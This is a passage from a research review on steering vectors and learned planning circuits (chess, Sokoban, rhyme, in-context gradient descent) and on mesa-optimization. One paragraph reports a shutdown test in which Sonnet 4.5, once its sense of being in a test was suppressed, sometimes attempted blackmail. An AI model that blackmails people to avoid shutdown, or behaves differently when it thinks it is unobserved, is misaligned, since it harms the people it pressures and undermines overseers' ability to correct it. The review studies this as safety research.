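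The weights help explain the result. The feed-forward layers respond about ten times as strongly to J-space vectors as to random vectors of the same length. Their response to the directions that single neurons write is no stronger than their response to random ones. A small set of attention heads also relays J-space content between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, chosen because they relay this content, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they zeroed randomly chosen heads.

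A circuit that could write to the J-space would thus reach many computations at once, and later layers would amplify the write. Such a circuit would matter most for tasks with unspoken intermediate steps. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage followed by a question or instruction about it, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions but nearly eliminated two-step reasoning.

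The J-space seems to carry decisions, among other things. In one test, the model had to repeat or change its previous choice depending on whether the last result had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the J-space content for "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice. Gurnee and colleagues also examined an artificial test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. It still declined in the other 93%, so the directions influenced its behavior but did not determine it.

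These experiments don't show that a single write by one component would have the same effect. The exchange of "France" for "China", for example, covered every position in the text and a whole band of layers. The exchanges also removed the old concept, while a component that only adds to the stream leaves "spider" in place, so its write has to compete with it. Gurnee and colleagues tested a related competition by giving the model a blend of two country names as input. In the early layers, the stream reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, with a sharp switch at some threshold. If added writes behave like blended inputs, an early write that is strong enough might override the old concept completely, and a slightly weaker one might have almost no effect.

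The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and a new category of words displaced the old one within a few tokens. A circuit would probably have to keep writing a concept for it to stay there. The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The main results come from Anthropic's own models, although an outside write-up, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

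### Whether later layers undo a write

Hahami and colleagues attribute the weak effect of their later injections partly to "residual recovery", in which the following layers reduce the disturbance. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) traced such a correction layer by layer in a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining a whole passage over many steps. The model's stream encodes how far along this process is. The researchers altered this signal at layer 6 and read it at later layers with small trained classifiers. By the final layers, the altered signal was almost indistinguishable from the normal one, unless they had pushed it to an extreme value.

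If later layers can cancel only a limited amount, part of any larger write still affects the output. Suppose they can cancel at most 2 logits and B leads A by 3. A write of 5 toward A then only produces a tie, but a write of 6 gives A a probability of 73%. This kind of correction would protect against small disturbances but do less against the strong writes discussed here.

Other vectors persist through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and compared the shift they caused at each later layer with the original vector. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later, stayed above 0.3 throughout, and rose again toward the end of the network. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so the shift may have shrunk or grown. But later layers seem to correct a trained vector less than an arbitrary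 one, perhaps because training selects for vectors that they don't remove.

A model can also correct itself in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them toward unrelated topics at every token. Asked about probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to describe body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability with the steering still on. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

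Most of this recovery seems to come from the model reading the text. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered one, and almost always succeeded when it did. Telling the steered model to stop when it went off topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%. This kind of correction works only when a write causes a visible error. If a write moves the model from one sensible plan to another, nothing in the text looks off topic.

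### Side effects and averages

Steering strong enough to change a model's behavior often degrades its output. McKenzie and colleagues had to set the strength separately for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced repetitive or incoherent text. The range of strengths that change the topic while leaving the model competent can be narrow. A trained circuit is subject to the same constraint, but training also adjusts the rest of the network around it, and no one makes that adjustment for an injected vector.

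Average results can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured how individual inputs responded to steering in 40 datasets. The size of the response varied widely, and some inputs responded in the opposite direction. If a vector changes the output by +3 logits on 70% of inputs and by −1 on the other 30%, the average of +1.8 looks like a reliable effect. The variation was similar across the models tested, so the data cause part of it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that this matters for safety, because a vector taken from one dataset may behave differently on another.

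Researchers commonly build a steering vector by taking the difference in activations between examples with and without some behavior and averaging over many pairs. Averaging can weaken the vector, because differences that disagree in direction cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that single differences have similar lengths across datasets, while the averaged vectors vary greatly in length. A hundred differences of length 10 average to a vector of length 10 if they all point the same way, and to one of length about 1 if they point in random directions. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in activations and how well steering worked.

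One remedy is to vary the size of the push with the input. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares adding the same vector everywhere with moving each token's activation along the chosen direction only until it reaches a target value. If the target is 5, a token at 2 moves by 3 and a token at 6 doesn't move, whereas a fixed push of 5 takes them to 7 and 11. A circuit inside a network can also vary its push, since it computes its write from the residual stream at each token. Experiments with fixed vectors therefore probably overstate how large a network's own writes are and understate how well a trained circuit could adjust them to each token.

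## Networks in which a planning or optimizing circuit has been found

Most steering experiments add a vector the experimenter chose, but researchers have found a few networks that learned in training to look ahead or run their own optimization. Such circuits can therefore form, despite arguments that training disfavors them. In one of these networks, researchers have measured how often other layers override the circuit's answer.

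### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search over possible moves. The network alone makes one forward pass per position and plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead within that single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

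The puzzles were meant to be positions where simple heuristics fail. The selection began with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move, and excluded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In each, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

To find where the network stores information about the third move, the researchers copied the activation at one square and one layer from a run on a slightly altered board into the original run. Doing this at layer 10 (counting from 0), on the square where the third move would land, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The average drop for the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move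 would land, was 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. A small classifier trained on the network's activations identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

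These tests of necessity show that the output depends heavily on the look-ahead in hard positions, though other components may still compensate for some of the damage. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found a second head in layer 12 that carries information back mainly in positions without a checkmate, while the first head matters most in positions with one. The two heads may complement each other, but these experiments removed only one route at a time. Nobody seems to have removed both, or separated direct from total effects, so the amount of self-repair is unknown.

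Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play and did not claim that the network compares several lines. Cruz examined 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other. He also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh. Cruz says his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

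### Late layers that override the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied what happens in the same network when look-ahead and heuristics lead to different moves. They read off the network's top move after each layer by zeroing the outputs of all later layers. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the top move after an intermediate layer was the winning one, but the final output was a different move.

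Filters like those of the earlier study yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so in about 27% of these hard positions, some layer produced the right move but the output did not. Most of the forgotten solutions involve giving up a piece, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Information about the third move was present, and zeroing the same attention weight lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In one example, zeroing that weight lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore adding about 1.8 to the log odds, but the move needed another 2.8 to reach 50%.

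In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first just before the last feed-forward layer. This is relevant to the idea that a circuit which finishes late leaves little room for correction. The look-ahead reaches the first move's square around layer 12, and the network's last layer is 14, but the little computation that remains is often enough to reverse the choice.

Sandmann and colleagues traced the reversal to a preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. To test this, they added a vector at layer 13 that reduces the weight on countering the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the same vector recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles. But this was a very strong intervention, since the vector was half as long as the average residual stream at that layer. It also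 solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of its success probably comes from more aggressive play on puzzles that reward aggression.

On the general set, the same setting recovered 62.4% of forgotten puzzles and solved 519 new ones in all. By these figures, about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten. The override accounts for roughly 40% of the network's failures but affects fewer than 5% of the puzzles. The last layer still helps a great deal in general. In a tournament between the readings from different layers, the full network was about 600 rating points stronger than the reading just before its last layer.

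The override doesn't match Leela's training target either. Leela's policy is trained to match how often an explicit search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93% of the visits on average. They think such positions probably never occurred in training, and that a sensible preference for safety carried over to these positions.

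In this network, heuristics can override a correct planner in unfamiliar positions. People who worry about optimizing circuits usually fear the reverse, that a planner with a bad criterion will override good heuristics. The chess result makes that outcome less certain, but it does not support the idea that many small paths dilute a planner's influence, because the opposition comes mainly from a few late components. The causal tests cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in several versions of Leela.

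### Planning in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in game model or search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so it computes nine layers in sequence using only three layers' weights. It also keeps its memory between moves, so waiting for five turns adds another 45 layers of computation.

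A chess transformer has to fit any extra step of look-ahead into its 15 layers, whereas the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million parameters, can run its recurrent layers again. Like the transformer's residual stream, the Sokoban network's memory is a running sum, although a learned gate can shrink the old contents before the network adds to them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. For each square, they trained linear classifiers to predict which direction the player would next enter it from and which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and become more accurate when the network has extra time.

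They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the plan so that the network would take the long one. They added a vector for "never" along the short route at every move and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Edited layer | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
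|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can push the network off it, but their results varied widely. The planned edits did much better at every layer. They show that editing the plan can determine a whole sequence of actions, at least if the experimenter keeps repeating part of the edit.

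Without that repetition, the network tends to recover. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited the network's plans on hard levels from a standard collection. In most cases, once they stopped editing, the network found a better plan and followed it. Their edits to a box's direction changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. They noticed that edits seemed to fail when the new direction would leave the box stuck, and that at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. The 82.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because three independent attempts at 49.3% would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. They also suggest that edits may have failed because they changed only one square, while the rest of the memory still held the old plan.

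The planner also needs time. On levels that the network solved only when given six extra turns to think, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. It seems to act greedily when its plan isn't finished. During training, it learned to partly compensate by walking in circles before committing, even though every step incurs a small penalty. Giving it six free turns at the start removed about 75% of the early circling. This is the closest Sokoban result to a measured conflict between planning and quick heuristics, but nobody seems to have identified a separate greedy circuit and tested it against the planner.

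### How the Sokoban planner chooses

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the mechanism in the weights. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each of which is a map of the grid. They identified 59 as "path channels", which represent future movement in a particular direction. The process works roughly as follows:

- The layers that read the game screen activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
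- Learned weights extend each path by a square at a time, with straight continuations stronger than turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
- Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

This fits the definition of an optimizing circuit better than anything found in the chess network, because the last step compares candidates and promotes one. When the researchers removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In another test, they made the values at walls positive, and the planned route went through a wall.

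Ablating the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Ablating 63% of the path channels therefore caused 72% of the full drop, which suggests that the remaining ones could do little to compensate. However, the ablation let each channel recompute its value from the previous observation, so the network could rebuild short-term plans but not keep long-term ones. The experiment therefore doesn't measure compensation cleanly.

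Editing the channels was more effective than editing along the directions found by classifiers. Changing the box and player channels forced a different move in 88.1% of cases, and changing the four channels that hold the next move for the whole grid did so in 99.7%. A plan may involve dozens of channels, but the network reads its action mainly from these four. A component that writes to them therefore decides the move regardless of the rest of the plan, even if it is a small part of the network.

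The planner's influence also depends on the size of its weights. The network was trained on 10 × 10 grids, but when the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level because it could keep longer paths stable.

An ordinary residual network can apparently learn to plan in Sokoban too. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one, and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues reports a plan representation with a causal effect. Reusing layers makes planning more efficient but doesn't seem to be required.

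### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer can also run an optimization over the examples in its prompt. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, argues that this is how some transformers learn from examples. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, and the task is to predict y for a new input x. A simple inner model predicts wx. Its error on example i is eᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ, and a step of gradient descent on the squared errors changes w by η Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for the new input then changes by

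η Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢx)

An attention head can compute this sum. It weights each example's error eᵢ by the product of xᵢ and x, and adds the weighted errors at the position of the new input. One attention layer can therefore perform one step if it uses these products directly as weights, without the usual normalization. The same layer can also update the errors stored with the examples, so the next layer can take another step.

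Take the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a new input of 2 and a step size of 0.1. The right answer is 6. Starting from w = 0, the prediction is 3 after one layer, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. Each layer halves the remaining error. Deleting a layer from this idealized network has the following effects:

| Deleted layer | What it added to the prediction | Fall in the final prediction | Share repaired |
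|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |

The later layers repair the damage by reading the remaining errors and correcting them. A network that runs an optimization across its layers may therefore look as redundant under deletion as one with many independent heuristics, so self-repair is poor evidence that a network has no optimizing circuit.

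The 2022 paper reports that trained transformers implement this construction, but mainly in small models with linear attention, and that this probably explains only a limited part of in-context learning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to predicting the next element of a sequence, proposing that the transformer builds a small model of that particular sequence as it processes it.

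The number of layers needed for each step of gradient descent depends on the inner model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites a proof that two transformer layers per step are enough when the inner model is a small two-layer neural network. Under that construction, 80 layers would allow 40 steps. The review describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple supervised tasks and very limited for more complex ones.

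A gradient-descent circuit fits the definition of an optimizing circuit only loosely, since it improves a single candidate instead of comparing several. Its objective, accurate prediction, is also what training rewards. On a pure regression task, no other heuristic competes with it. Language models do have competing mechanisms, such as memorized facts, but nobody seems to have identified a gradient-descent circuit in a language model and tested whether that circuit or a competing mechanism determines the answer.

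### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The case closest to ordinary language models involves rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a couplet, it chooses the rhyme word first and writes the second line toward it, rather than finding a rhyme at the end. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the features for the planned word and injected features for another word. This changed the line's ending only when they did it at the line break before the second line, several tokens before the rhyme.

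The later paper repeated the test on open models and got a different result. Injecting a word while the model composed the line made that word appear in 1,545 lines, and it was the first word in 1,540 of them. The injection never redirected the rhyme under any of six ways of counting. It was strong enough to decide the next token but did not act as a plan. The paper notes that its method finds features that write a rhyme word, so it can detect a plan only if the plan is visible through such features.

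Other experiments on open models support a weaker kind of planning. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme family in every model, while steering at the line break worked only in some. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that in Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

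The researchers then gave the models those in-between words without any steering, and the original rhyme came back nearly 60% of the time. One would expect it to return less often if the models had written the middle of the line to lead to the new rhyme. They conclude that these models plan forward, by choosing a rhyme early, but do little backward planning, in which the chosen word shapes the words before it.

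Backward planning was clearer in question answering. *What's the plan?* steered 23 models toward an answer that begins with a consonant, and all of them became more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before the answer. But the article is only one word away from its noun, so the models don't have to plan far ahead.

A stricter test is to replace the internal state at one position and layer with the state from a run with a different target rhyme, and see whether the output switches to that rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a place that passes this test a "causally active planning site", and distinguishes it from a place where a classifier can read the coming rhyme but the test fails. A classifier might be able to read the rhyme at the line break even if the model doesn't use that information to generate later tokens.

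Most of these experiments replace one rhyme with another, so they don't show what happens when a planned rhyme conflicts with the most natural next words. Nobody seems to have measured that conflict directly, or how much other heads restore the original plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite related conflicts in language models, where intermediate layers contain the right answer but late layers override it, either after false examples in the prompt or to agree with the user.

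### What the known planners optimize for

The evidence for planning is clearest where training rewarded planning most directly. Leela learned from the results of an explicit search, so its training target already reflected look-ahead. Sokoban levels often cannot be solved greedily. The gradient-descent studies used tasks where the best strategy is to fit a model to the examples. Results are most mixed for language models, which learn from ordinary text. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often planning circuits form in networks trained on other tasks, or how strong they are there.

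They also provide little evidence about circuits with objectives of their own. The Sokoban network comes closest, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) present it as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Training penalizes each step by 0.1, so the network should prefer short routes, but the values in its path channels don't record a route's length. The network takes whichever route connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one because paths grow a few squares at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

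The internal criterion therefore differs from the reward, as in the example of the maze with red doors, but here the difference is harmless because the network still pushes boxes onto targets. Its shortcut is a different way of estimating what training rewarded, not a competing goal. It's also debatable whether a preference built into how paths grow counts as an objective that the network represents.

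In the chess network, heuristics overrode a planner that had the right answer. In the Sokoban network, a planner controls behavior, and in that task the planner usually serves the reward. Nobody seems to have traced the case that matters most for learned goals, in which a network's planner pursues something training didn't reward while its heuristics favor the trained behavior.
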